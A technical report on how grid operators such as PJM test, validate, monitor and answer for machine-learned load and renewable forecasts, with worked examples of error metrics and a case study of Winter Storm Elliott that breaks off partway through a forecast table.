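# Accountability for machine-learned forecasts in energy operations

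## How power systems use forecasts and who can be held to account for them

An energy forecast is an estimate of how much electricity customers will use, or how much wind and solar plants will produce, over the coming minutes, hours or days. Grid operators, utilities and power-plant owners use these estimates to decide which plants to start and how much spare capacity to hold. Some utilities also forecast weather and wildfire ignition, and cut off customers' power when a live line might start a fire. Machine-learned models now produce many of these forecasts. When a forecast is wrong, the people who have to explain the error are often not the people who have to pay for it. Reliability standards, market rules, contracts and, lately, laws on artificial intelligence determine who has to do each.

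### Why supply has to match load

Load is the electricity demand on a system at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). In each region, a system operator keeps supply and load equal in real time. The United States has more than 60 of these operators, officially called balancing authorities, according to the Department of Energy's *How it Works*.

When supply falls below load, the frequency of the alternating current drops. Generators then vibrate in ways that can permanently damage them, so many disconnect automatically. Each disconnection removes more supply, so the frequency drops further, and without intervention the whole grid can collapse. In February 2021 the Texas operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), stopped such a decline by having utilities cut off customers in rotation over three days.

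PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, recalculates its imbalance every two seconds. Its balancing manual (PJM, 2026) defines the imbalance as the gap between scheduled and actual flows to neighbouring grids, corrected for frequency. Software then adjusts the output of power plants to close the gap. But it can only adjust plants that are already running, and a large steam plant can take many hours to start. PJM sometimes alerts the slowest plants as much as six days ahead. It therefore has to choose its plants before it knows the load, so it needs a forecast.

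### From weather data to dispatch

PJM combines weather forecasts from three vendors in a weighted average, adjusted for each vendor's past performance (PJM, 2023). It then forecasts load in ten zones, using the combined weather forecast, past load and weather, and flags for weekdays and holidays. The load forecast is updated hourly and covers the next seven days.

Several of the models that do this are learned forecasters, meaning they take their parameters from past data. Two common kinds are neural networks and boosted trees. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on past days. Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the error that the earlier trees left.

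The older standard was linear regression, which finds the best straight line through past data. Regression also takes its coefficients from data, so the boundary between it and machine learning is not sharp. But an engineer fixes the shape of a regression in advance, whereas a neural network learns the shape too. This matters because the relationship between load and temperature is not a straight line. At PJM, one extra degree Fahrenheit adds about 400 MW in mild weather and about 2,600 MW on the hottest days. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives this kind of nonlinearity as the reason for moving beyond linear models.

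ISO New England, the operator for the six New England states, has used neural networks for short-term load forecasts for over 20 years, according to Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*. Other methods remain in use alongside learned forecasters. PJM, for example, blends forecasts from its neural networks with those from algorithms that search for past days with similar weather. ERCOT also combines models for newer uses. It averages seven kinds of learned model to forecast the charge held in batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers, and it keeps a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

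PJM's dispatchers, the control-room staff who direct the plants, modify the load forecast throughout their shift with help from a forecasting team. One of the algorithms only suggests similar past days, and the operator chooses among them. The load forecast PJM uses may therefore differ from anything a model produced, so anyone investigating a bad forecast needs both the model's output and the figure PJM used.

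The next step is commitment, the decision about which plants will be online in each hour of the following day. PJM does this in two passes and uses its own load forecast only in the second. At 11:00 on the day before, it starts calculating the cheapest set of plants that can meet the demand buyers have bid for, plus reserve (PJM, 2026). Buyers may bid for too little, so PJM then runs a reliability commitment with its updated load forecast and starts extra plants where the first pass fell short.

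Reserve is generating capacity that the operator holds ready to cover forecast errors and plant failures. For its day-ahead scheduling reserve PJM (2026) uses a simple formula in its emergency manual:

$$\text{reserve} = \text{forecast peak load} \times (\text{under-forecast error} + \text{forced outage rate})$$

The forced outage rate is the share of capacity lost to unplanned failures. PJM recalculates this rate and the forecast error term once a year from three years of history. For the error term, it counts only under-forecasts, because only those can leave it short of capacity, and it sets the term at the 80th percentile. The manual's wording is unclear, but if it means the 80th percentile of past under-forecasts, a fifth of them were larger than the allowance. The reserve is therefore not sized for PJM's worst days, which is reasonable, since covering every possible miss would mean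 paying for plants that almost never run.

On the operating day, PJM forecasts load at five-minute intervals for the next six hours by drawing a smooth curve from recently measured load into the hourly forecast. Dispatch software uses this forecast to produce possible instructions for each plant, and the dispatchers select the best solution. By this stage, measurements are correcting most forecast errors, but they come too late to reverse a decision made the day before to leave a slow-starting plant switched off.

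### A worked example

Suppose an operator forecasts a peak of 100,000 MW for a hot afternoon. It expects up to 2% of under-forecast and 3% of outages, so it holds 5,000 MW of reserve. The actual load turns out to be 108,000 MW. (The numbers are invented but not outlandish: at 2,600 MW per degree, a temperature forecast three degrees too low would account for 7,800 MW.) Even if every plant runs perfectly, the shortfall is

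$$108{,}000 - (100{,}000 + 5{,}000) = 3{,}000 \text{ MW}.$$

In practice, a forecast error causes trouble before it uses up all of PJM's reserve, because the operator has to keep enough available to cover the largest single loss its system could suffer.

The Department of Energy describes the usual order of remedies. First, the operator calls on all available power whatever the cost, including imports from other grids. Next, it has large customers cut their consumption as their contracts require, and appeals to the public to use less. Last, it orders utilities to disconnect customers, usually for a few hours at a time and sparing hospitals and water treatment plants.

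If neighbours can send 1,000 MW and contracted customers cut their use by another 1,000 MW, the system is still 1,000 MW short. Many operators would then lower the voltage slightly, which reduces consumption a little without disconnecting anyone. Recent tests at PJM cut load by 0.7%, or about 750 MW on a system of this size. Utilities would have to disconnect customers to cover the remaining 250 MW.

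PJM's list is longer and in a somewhat different order. PJM first recalls exports, then calls on contracted customers, then buys emergency power from its members and neighbours. The American Public Power Association describes a newer step, just before voltage reduction, in which large customers with backup generators must be ready to switch to them within 15 minutes. Dispatchers may change the order, and they may have to, because some remedies are faster than others. PJM's contracted customers get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, while transmission companies have to shed load within five minutes. If the forecast error becomes apparent late enough, disconnecting customers may be the only remedy fast enough.

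If the forecast is the same but actual load is 92,000 MW, the system has 8,000 MW too much scheduled, in addition to its reserve. Nobody loses power. Plants reduce output towards the lowest level at which they can run, the operator exports what it can, and the money spent starting unneeded plants is wasted. Too much generation can also threaten reliability, though this is rarer. When load threatens to fall to the combined minimum output of the running plants, PJM has a separate set of light-load procedures that end with ordering units to reduce output or shut down.

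During a winter storm in January 2026, PJM forecast load above its record winter peak of 147 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), but actual load stayed under 140 GW, according to its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). PJM's possible explanations included building closures and temperatures well above the forecast. It had been conserving oil at power plants for the peaks it expected.

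A blackout is much worse than some wasted fuel, so anyone who adjusts a demand forecast by hand has a reason to bias it upward. The average error alone is not enough to show whether they do.

### Average error, bias and tail error

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|A_t - F_t|}{A_t}$$

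Here $A_t$ is the actual load in hour $t$, $F_t$ is the forecast and $n$ is the number of hours. In the worked example, the under-forecast scores 8,000/108,000, or 7.4%, and the over-forecast scores 8,000/92,000, or 8.7%. Both errors are 8,000 MW, but MAPE penalises the harmless over-forecast slightly more because it divides by the actual load.

MAPE also ignores whether a forecast is too high or too low. Bias, the average of $F_t - A_t$, shows the direction of the error. A forecast that is 2% high one day and 2% low the next has a MAPE of about 2% and almost no bias. One that is 2% low every day has the same MAPE but a negative bias, which uses up part of the reserve each day.

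A tail error is a rare, large error, and it barely moves an average. If a forecast is off by 1.5% on 29 days of a month and by 7.4% on one day, its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for the month is 1.7%, which most operators would be happy with. ISO New England's goals are 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August.

PJM's figures show the same pattern. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put its average forecast error in June 2026 at 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at peak. Yet on eight days that month the forecast missed the daily peak by more than 3%, and the worst misses were 7.47% too high and 6.00% too low. Four of the eight forecasts were too high and four too low, so that month's large errors show no sign of bias in either direction. In the February edition, Smith and Kimmel (2026) gave an average error of 1.73% for January, when the storm arrived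 and PJM's forecast was off by at least 7 GW.

Large forecast errors become more likely under distribution shift, when present conditions are unlike the data on which the model was trained. Rooftop solar panels cause a gradual shift by lowering the midday load that the grid has to serve, and regular retraining can keep up with it. Sudden changes are harder to handle. *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026), a review of the July 2026 heat, when load reached about 159,000 MW, lists the effect of wildfire smoke on both load and solar output among the challenges. Smoke blocks sunlight and so can lower solar output and air-conditioning use together, and a model trained on few smoky days has had little chance to learn by how much.

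### The parties and what each can answer for

By the time a forecast reaches a power plant, several organisations have had a hand in it.

| Party | Part in the chain | Main route to accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Weather provider | Forecasts temperature, wind and cloud | Its contract with the operator |
| Model vendor | Builds or maintains the forecasting model | Its contract, and AI law where that applies |
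| Forecasting staff | Train, select and adjust models | Their employer |
| System operator | Sets reserve, commits and dispatches plants, orders disconnections | Its regulator and its members |
| Generator | Runs when told to; often forecasts its own wind or solar output | Market charges and penalties |
| Customer | Uses the power and sometimes agrees to use less | Seldom answers for the forecast, but bears much of the cost |

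Laws on AI usually distinguish between the provider, which develops or supplies a model, and the deployer, which uses the model in its operations. An operator that builds its own learned forecaster has both roles.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Energy operations involve four kinds of accountability, which often fall to different parties.

Accountability to a regulator falls mainly on the system operator. In the United States, the operator must meet standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. One of them allows an operator's imbalance to stay outside a set limit for no more than 30 minutes. Because this standard tests the outcome, an operator with a poor forecast and plenty of reserve will still pass. PJM beat its own 99% target on this measure in every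 month of 2025 and the first half of 2026, including the months with the large errors above. The European Union regulates some AI systems directly. Under its AI Act, a system in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component", and its provider and deployer then take on extra duties. Whether those duties apply to a forecasting model therefore depends on whether it fits that term.

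Market charges apply without proof of fault. A market participant pays an imbalance charge when its actual output or consumption differs from its schedule. For example, a wind farm that schedules 100 megawatt-hours and delivers 80 pays for the missing 20. When the system operator PJM buys emergency power, it divides the cost among the buyers in its market, even if the error was in its own forecast. Several of PJM's emergency steps also trigger an assessment of whether generators delivered the capacity they had sold, so an under-forecast by the operator can help cause the hours in which generators face penalties. PJM under-forecast its load in December 2022, and a long dispute followed over who should pay.

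In court, the issue is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. A claimant generally has to show that somebody breached a duty owed to them or broke a contract, and that this caused the loss. Causation is difficult to prove when a long series of forecasts, decisions and events led to the loss. If the weather forecast was three degrees off, a dispatcher then lowered the load forecast by hand, and two plants failed that afternoon, each party can blame the others.

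The fourth kind operates inside the organisation and is the only one that routinely examines the forecast itself. PJM's forecasting team reviews its errors daily and explains its performance in writing each month. For June 2026, the team attributed all eight large misses to the weather: unexpected heat, cool air, missing clouds and thunderstorms. These explanations are plausible, but they do not show whether the temperature forecast was wrong or the load model would have erred even with the right temperatures. Staff can check this by rerunning the model with the weather that actually occurred.

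### Validation and assurance

Accountability after a failure depends heavily on what people checked beforehand. Validation means testing whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. A forecast with a MAPE of 1.7% may be good enough for deciding when a plant can close for maintenance but unfit for setting reserve if its worst under-forecasts reach 7%.

Assurance is broader than validation. It is the evidence, checks and reviews that justify confidence in a system to someone other than its builder. A forecasting team can validate a model on its own, but assurance requires that a regulator, an auditor or a new shift supervisor be able to see which data the team tested the model on, whether it had already tuned the model on the same data, which version was running on a given day, and who approved it. If a model passes a sound test that nobody recorded, it has been validated but there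 is very little assurance. A model can also have many documented approvals that all rest on a weak test.

Machine learning makes assurance harder because it is difficult to see how a model arrives at a forecast. ERCOT cites this as one reason grid operators have been slow to adopt machine learning, and it recommends explanation techniques such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of a given prediction. An engineer using SHAP might find that a load forecast rose by 3,000 MW mainly because of humidity, which helps a dispatcher decide whether to override the forecast. But the explanation is not evidence that the forecast is right, since a forecast can be clearly explained and still be 8,000 MW too low.

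## How an operator tests a forecasting model before relying on it

The best evidence that a forecasting model works is its record on days outside its training data. A trial on such days can still lead an operator to pick the wrong model, for example because it ran for one calm month or because its score ignored the most expensive errors. The Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Energy Forecasting Solutions is a guide to avoiding these mistakes. Forecast vendors, researchers and users wrote it under IEA Wind, a research collaboration within the framework of the International Energy Agency. IEA Wind approved the second and latest edition in early 2022, according to its *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection*. The guide covers wind and solar forecasts, but most of its procedure also suits load forecasts.

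The IEA Wind guide is voluntary. *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (2024), a short summary of the guide, criticizes the industry's lack of standards for designing forecasting systems or evaluating forecasts. *Task 51* (Draxl, Giebel and Möhrlen, 2025) describes joint work with the International Electrotechnical Commission on TS 63531, a technical specification for evaluating wind and solar forecasts. Until it is published, an investigator who thinks an operator ran a poor trial can cite good practice but not an industry standard.

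The procedure has three phases: preparation, execution, and an evaluation that leads to a decision. The first edition, from 2019, details the steps. The second edition keeps the same phases and adds guidance on probabilistic forecasts and on measurement data.

### Deciding what to test

*Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions Part 2* (Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner, 2019) begins with whether a trial is worth its cost. With many vendors, a trial for a portfolio under 100 MW can easily cost more than a year of forecasts. For a portfolio over 1,000 MW spread across a large area, a full trial is expensive, and a trial at a few sites may not represent the rest. In both cases it suggests judging vendors on their methods and then tying payment to performance. All three editors worked for forecasting companies, which bear part of the cost of trials, so they had some interest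 in fewer trials.

An operator that goes ahead should decide, before it invites anyone, how far ahead it needs forecasts, in which kinds of weather, and which score will determine the winner. The lead time alone can change the result. In *IEA Wind Recommended Practice for the Implementation of Renewable Forecasting Solutions*, Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a wind-speed forecast for a weather station on the Danish coast, one with a 5 km grid and the other with a 15 km grid. The finer grid did better for the first 12 hours and the coarser grid after that. An operator that commits plants a day ahead but tests forecasts six hours ahead would choose the wrong version.

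An operator that picks its score after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the model it prefers, so the date on which it wrote down the criteria is useful evidence. It can also hire an independent administrator to run the trial, which Möhrlen and colleagues favour because it builds trust among all parties. A regulator then has results from someone who did not build the model and does not have to defend buying it.

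### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Vendors need past data from the site to train their models. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend at least 12 months where the seasons differ, although three to six months can be enough elsewhere. A longer history can make the trial less fair, because advanced learned forecasters tend to gain more from it than other methods do. If the trial supplies three years of data and the wind farms that need forecasts have only six months, a learned forecaster may win the trial and then do worse in use.

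The data also need labels. A wind farm's output may have dropped because the wind fell or because the operator ordered it to cut back, and a model that cannot tell these apart will learn the wrong relationship between wind and output. The labels also need to cover simpler details, such as whether a time stamp marks the start or the end of the hour.

A back-test runs a model on past days as if they were in the future. For example, an analyst might train a model on data from 2021 to 2024 and have it forecast each day of 2025, using only what the operator would have known at the time. Holding out a whole year ensures that the test includes every season.

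The main danger in a back-test is data leakage, which means that information from the test period, or from after the moment of the forecast, reaches the model. If the analyst splits the data by picking hours at random, the model may be trained on the load at 3 pm and 5 pm on a hot afternoon and then tested on the load at 4 pm, which it can estimate by interpolation. It will score very well, but the score will be almost no evidence of how well it can forecast the next day's load.

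Some leakage is harder to spot. A back-test that uses measured temperatures instead of forecast ones leaves out weather forecast error, which PJM's team blamed for its large misses in June 2026. Repeated testing also leaks information. An analyst who tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on 2025 data has in effect fitted the model to that year, and needs data from another, unused period for the final test.

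A pretrained model is one that its developer has already trained on a large collection of time series. Because many operators publish their past load, that collection may include the year an operator uses to test the model. The operator cannot rule this out unless the developer discloses the training data. The simplest remedy is to test the model on days after its release.

### Running the trial blind

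A live trial avoids most leakage because nobody yet knows the outcome. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend that, before the trial starts, the organiser allow two weeks for questions, send every answer to every vendor, and test the data connections for a week. The organiser keeps the vendors anonymous to one another and gives them all the same start and end dates.

Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions Part 3*, base the length of a trial on a common rule of thumb that a sample needs about 30 independent observations. Weather stays correlated for three or four days, so they multiply 30 by three or four to get 90 to 120 days. A trial of that length averages out some of the luck, but one that runs from March to June includes no winter. They consider a full year ideal for measuring basic performance.

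Möhrlen and colleagues write that cheating by vendors is "not that uncommon" when the rules allow it. A vendor can replace its forecast after the deadline, when better information is available, or even after the event. It can also improve its average by not submitting forecasts for difficult days. The organiser can prevent late changes by logging and copying each forecast when it arrives. For missing forecasts, their guide recommends removing those periods from every vendor's score. This is fair to the vendors, but it may discard the days the operator cares about most. The organiser could keep those days in the test by scoring a crude substitute, such as last week's load, in place of each missing forecast.

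The operator can also run the new model beside the old one without acting on its forecasts, which engineers often call shadow running. Möhrlen and colleagues suggest a version of this for trials too short to be conclusive, in which the operator receives the new forecasts in real time and compares their errors with those of the running system. Shadow running exposes faults that a back-test misses, such as a weather file that arrives late every Sunday. It needs few extra resources if the old model has to run anyway, and it poses no risk to customers.

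### Beating a simple forecast

An error of 2% may be excellent in a stormy spring and poor in a mild autumn. To allow for this, analysts compare the model with a baseline that takes no skill to produce. For wind over the next few hours the usual baseline is persistence, the assumption that output will stay as it is. For load, a natural choice is the load at the same hour a week earlier. The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

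$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one is negative.

In the Danish comparison, Möhrlen and colleagues measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the mean absolute error to forecasts that give a range of probabilities. Their reference forecast had an error of 1.6635. Six to eleven hours ahead, the fine grid had an error of 1.140 and the coarse grid 1.159, so their skill scores, which measure the reduction in error from the reference, were 31.5% and 30.3%. Over the full 48 hours, the coarse grid had the higher skill score, at 34.3% compared with 32.5% for the fine grid.

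Gaps of one or two percentage points may be luck. The Diebold-Mariano test, which dates from 1995, checks for this. For each day $t$, the analyst subtracts the second model's loss from the first's to get $d_t$, where the loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or anything else the operator cares about. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

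Here $n$ is the number of days, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart, and $K$ is the number of days over which the differences stay correlated. If the models are equally good, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 should occur about 5% of the time.

The covariance terms make a large difference. Suppose one model beats another by 0.16 percentage points on average over 120 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. Treating the days as independent gives a statistic of 2.2, which looks significant. If correlation between neighbouring days quadruples the term in brackets, the statistic falls to 1.1, and the apparent advantage may be due to chance. Moehrlen and colleagues advise ignoring differences that are not significant when making the final choice. The operator can then choose between the models on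 price or support.

### Where simple models win

Newer and larger models do not always beat older ones. In *IISE PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge 2025*, Roy, Pyltsov and Hu (2025) compared twelve models on two years of hourly load from PG&E, a Californian utility, with temperature and sunlight data from five sites. They trained the models on each year and tested them on the other. They also ran a growing-window test, in which a model trains on an opening stretch of data, forecasts the next stretch, and then repeats this with a longer opening stretch. The table gives the MAPE for five of the models.

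| Model | Train on year 1, test on year 2 | Train on year 2, test on year 1 | Growing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 5.5% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Small neural network | 5.6% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Piecewise linear regression | 6.8% | 6.0% | 4,820% |
| Transformer | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| TimeGPT (pretrained) | 14.3% | 14.8% | Not run |

Boosted trees outperformed both a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, and TimeGPT, a pretrained model for time series. They also took far less time to train than TimeGPT. Roy and colleagues attribute the complex models' weaker performance to limited training data and few inputs.

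The comparison puts TimeGPT at a disadvantage, however. The other models used the weather and calendar to forecast each hour of the day separately. TimeGPT forecast one day at a time and took its own previous forecasts as input, so its errors could build up. The contest withheld the actual load for its final test year, so the researchers kept recent load out of their models. A system operator knows yesterday's load and would use it. The temperatures also appear to be measurements rather than forecasts, which would make every model look more accurate than it would be in operation.

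The result supports the fairly narrow conclusion that boosted trees are hard to beat with two years of data and no recent load data. It does not establish that boosted trees beat the small neural network, since the gap in the first test is 0.1 points and Roy and colleagues report no significance test. They also did not include a naive baseline, so the skill of even the best model is unknown.

The piecewise regression had a MAPE of 4,820% even though it is a simple model. A variant of MAPE that limits each error to 200% was only 13% for the same forecasts, so a few absurd values must have caused most of the average error. A straight line fitted to a few months of weather can be very wrong when it is extended into another season.

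### Passing on average and failing at the peak

Boosted trees have the opposite weakness. They build forecasts from the loads in their training data, so they can hardly predict a load much above those. In the PG&E data, the highest load of the first year was 15% above the highest of the second. A model trained only on the second year almost certainly missed that peak by at least 13%, even though its average error was 5.6%.

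The same thing can happen in an acceptance test. Suppose model A misses 29 daily peaks by 1.2% and one by 8.6%, while model B misses all thirty by 1.6%. Model A's average is

$$\frac{29 \times 1.2\% + 8.6\%}{30} \approx 1.4\%.$$

Model A has the lower MAPE, and both models would meet ISO New England's winter goal of 1.8%. But if model A under-forecasts a 108,000 MW peak on its bad day, its forecast is about 9,300 MW too low. With 5,000 MW of reserve, the operator is 4,300 MW short even if every plant runs. Model B would miss that peak by about 1,700 MW, which the reserve would easily cover.

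Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large errors more weight. The root mean squared error, the square root of that average, is 2.0% for model A and 1.6% for model B, so the ranking reverses. This measure is better, but it still depends on the trial having included the bad day.

For a stress test, the analyst picks the hottest and coldest days on record, along with holidays, storms and sudden changes in wind, and keeps them out of the training data. The analyst should choose them by weather and calendar, because choosing the days the old model got wrong would favour any replacement. They then run the model with the weather forecasts issued at the time and rerun it with the measured weather, as in a review of past misses. They should report the largest under-forecast in megawatts alongside the reserve.

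The analyst can also test the model on temperatures higher than any in the record. PJM's load climbs steeply on the hottest days, so raising the temperature input by three degrees Fahrenheit should raise the forecast by several thousand megawatts. If the forecast barely changes, the model is failing to extrapolate beyond its training data. The weather input needs a similar test, particularly if it comes from an AI weather model, because those can also fail on record-breaking weather.

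Stress tests are better at rejecting models than at certifying them, because extreme days are scarce. If a model passes on all of $n$ independent extreme days, the highest failure rate $p$ consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For five days that is 45%, so a model that passed on all five might still fail on almost half of future extreme days. For twenty days it is 14%.

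For some decisions the question is only whether an event will happen, such as a sudden drop in wind output. Here an average can even reward the less useful forecast. Möhrlen and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasts of a steep change in wind power. The one that got the size and speed of the change right but the timing wrong had the largest mean absolute error, 0.08 of capacity, against 0.06 and 0.05 for the others. They recommend counting hits, misses and false alarms instead. One summary of these counts is the critical success index:

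$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The index gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. The two errors are seldom equally bad in forecasts of power shortages, and they are not equally bad in a wildfire forecast that can lead a utility to cut off customers, so the operator should also look at the number of misses and the number of false alarms separately.

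### Forecasting a range

A model can forecast a quantile instead of a single number. A quantile is a level that the load should stay below with a given probability. Which quantile the operator needs depends on its costs. Möhrlen and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to take a precaution costing $C$ against a loss $L$ if the probability of the loss exceeds $C/L$. If starting an extra plant costs $200,000 and prevents a $10 million loss, the plant is worth starting whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%.

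Pinball loss is a score for quantile forecasts. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile $\tau$ and an actual load $A$, it is

$$L_\tau(A,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(A-q) & \text{if } A \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-A) & \text{if } A < q \end{cases}$$

If the forecast 90% quantile is 105,000 MW and the load reaches 108,000 MW, the pinball loss is 0.9 × 3,000, or 2,700. If the load reaches 102,000 MW, the loss is 0.1 × 3,000, or 300. The loss for an under-forecast is therefore nine times the loss for an over-forecast of the same size, and the forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting the true 90% quantile. Averaging the pinball loss over all quantiles and doubling it gives the CRPS from the Danish comparison.

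Many learned forecasters produce only single numbers, and conformal prediction is a way to put an interval around them. The analyst takes $n$ past days that the model did not train on and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For an interval that should contain the load with probability $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the error in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past days and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2,500 MW and tomorrow's forecast is 100,000 MW, the interval runs from 97,500 to 102,500 MW.

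The method works with any model, though a bad model gets a wide interval. But it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new day's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of past errors. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the past 99 days were mild and tomorrow brings record heat, tomorrow's error will probably rank near the top or exceed all the past errors, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Adaptive versions restore the 90% average over time by widening the interval after each miss, but they do so only after the load has already fallen outside it.

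Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all days. If one day in nine is hot, an interval could contain the load on 95% of mild days and only 50% of hot ones and still reach 90% overall. A high target also requires more data, with at least 99 past days needed for a 99% interval. After a 120-day trial, the half-width of that interval is the largest error in the trial, so an operator that uses it to set reserve is relying on a single day's error.

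### Testing the people who use the forecast

Dispatchers can change a forecast, so a test of the model alone leaves out part of the process. The easiest check is to store both the model's forecast and the final one and score each against the actual load. If the changes raise the average error but remove the worst under-forecasts, they may well be worth keeping. If they raise the average error and also make the worst under-forecasts larger, the dispatchers should trust the model more.

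Records of this kind contain few disasters, which is a reason to run experiments. An experimenter can show operators a mixture of good and bad forecasts in a simulator and count how often they accept a bad one or reject a good one. Both counts matter because an operator who accepts every forecast will look excellent as long as the model is right.

Evidence from experiments with grid operators is limited. In 2022 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, studied how operators work with a neural-network assistant, but its pilot had only one participant. One participant can show that a display is confusing, but estimating an error rate for operators in general requires more people. IEA Wind's forecasting group has since tried games. Corinna Möhrlen, one of its managers, told Jørgensen (2025) that two games had let forecast users test their understanding of probabilistic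 forecasts and had shown the group what prevents people from using them. These results help with training, but they are weaker evidence of what a dispatcher would do when reserves are running out.

### Accepting the model and monitoring it

At the end of the trial, the operator compares the results with the criteria it wrote down at the start. A market operator may also do this for forecasts it did not commission. AEMO in Australia, for example, runs an acceptance test before it uses a wind or solar farm's own forecast. An operator that plans to blend several forecasts should check whether they make the same mistakes, as well as how accurate each one is. Möhrlen and colleagues point out that the two most accurate forecasts may make the same mistakes, in which case a less accurate forecast with different mistakes would improve the blend more than the second-best one.

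The contract can then tie the vendor's payment to performance, but the vendor will optimise whatever the contract measures. Möhrlen and colleagues warn that a vendor paid according to average error has a reason to damp its forecasts and avoid predicting sharp changes. A buyer that wanted warning of those changes would have a weak complaint, since the vendor delivered what the contract rewarded.

Approval covers the model and conditions that the operator tested, and both can change. A supplier may update its weather model, wind turbines age, and customers install solar panels. The gradual loss of accuracy that can follow is called drift. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring on two time scales. Monthly scores are too noisy to measure overall performance but can expose a sudden fault, such as wrong information about which turbines are out for maintenance. Scores over more than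 six months reveal slower changes. Möhrlen and colleagues also advise splitting the errors by lead time, time of day, output level and weather type, because a model can get worse on windy evenings while its overall score stays the same.

A running total can detect a small, steady bias sooner than a monthly average. Let $u_t$ be the under-forecast on day $t$ as a percentage of load, negative if the forecast was too high. The operator updates

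$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + u_t - 0.5)$$

each day and investigates when $C_t$ passes 5. Errors that alternate in sign mostly cancel out. A model that starts to under-forecast by 1% every day adds half a point a day and triggers the alarm in about eleven days, even if its MAPE is no higher than before. Both thresholds are choices, and lower ones catch drift earlier at the price of more false alarms.

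The operator can also monitor the model's inputs. A forecast temperature above anything in the training data warns the operator that the load forecast may be unreliable, while there is still time to add reserve or start another plant. When an alarm turns out to be real, operators usually retrain the model on recent data. The old trial is not evidence for the retrained model, which needs its own back-test on days later than its new training data. The operator should keep the previous version available in case the new one fails.

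## PJM in December 2022: a missed load forecast and the dispute over who should pay

On 23 and 24 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's load forecasts were more than 9,000 MW too low at each day's peak. Almost a quarter of its generating capacity failed during the same storm. PJM declared two emergencies but did not have to disconnect any customers. Generators that fell short during the emergencies owed $1.8 billion in penalties, and some of them argued that PJM's forecast errors were a reason to cancel the penalties. The dispute ended in a settlement that cut the penalties by about a third and did not decide whether the forecast had been at fault.

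### How PJM made its forecasts

PJM is the largest grid operator in the United States and serves about 65 million people. In its 2023 overview, PJM lists eight load forecasting models. Four are neural networks. One of them uses past load and temperature, another replaces temperature with an index of how hot or cold the air feels, and two have settings for sudden changes in the weather. Two more models look for past days with similar weather. The last two are blends, one of forecasts from vendors and one of PJM's own. (Another slide counts fifteen models, perhaps because it includes variants.)

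According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), the models train on three years of past data, and their forecasts are combined in a weighted average. Support staff then review the weather and each model's known weaknesses, recommend adjustments for the next day, and agree on the final forecast with the dispatchers.

PJM's staff give holidays extra attention because load is harder to predict when schools and businesses close. At least two days ahead, they check how far the models missed on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any repeated bias. Past holiday forecasts had been too high more often than too low, so the staff had changed their methods to lower the forecasts.

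### Two low forecasts

*Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz, 2023), a critical review of PJM's decisions, showed that weather forecasts had predicted the cold a week ahead. On 19 December, PJM's forecasting team emailed the dispatchers a warning of blizzards and extreme cold. On 22 December, the forecasters and dispatchers raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW. The actual peak was 136,010 MW, so the increase was about a fifth of what was needed.

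The team's judgement probably increased the error in the Christmas Eve forecast. It prepared that forecast on the 23rd, when load was running below the forecast for that day. The team concluded that the holiday was reducing load and would do so again on the 24th, and it lowered its forecast for the 24th from a preliminary 124,000 MW to a final 121,723 MW. Later on the 23rd, load climbed far above that day's forecast, and the peak on the 24th was 131,113 MW.

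Sotkiewicz lists the successive forecasts for the hours in which load peaked on the evening of the 23rd and the morning of the 24th.

| Forecast made at | For 18:00 on 23 December | For 08:00 on 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| 05:45 the day before | 123,499 MW (9.32% low) | 119,745 MW (8.62% low) |
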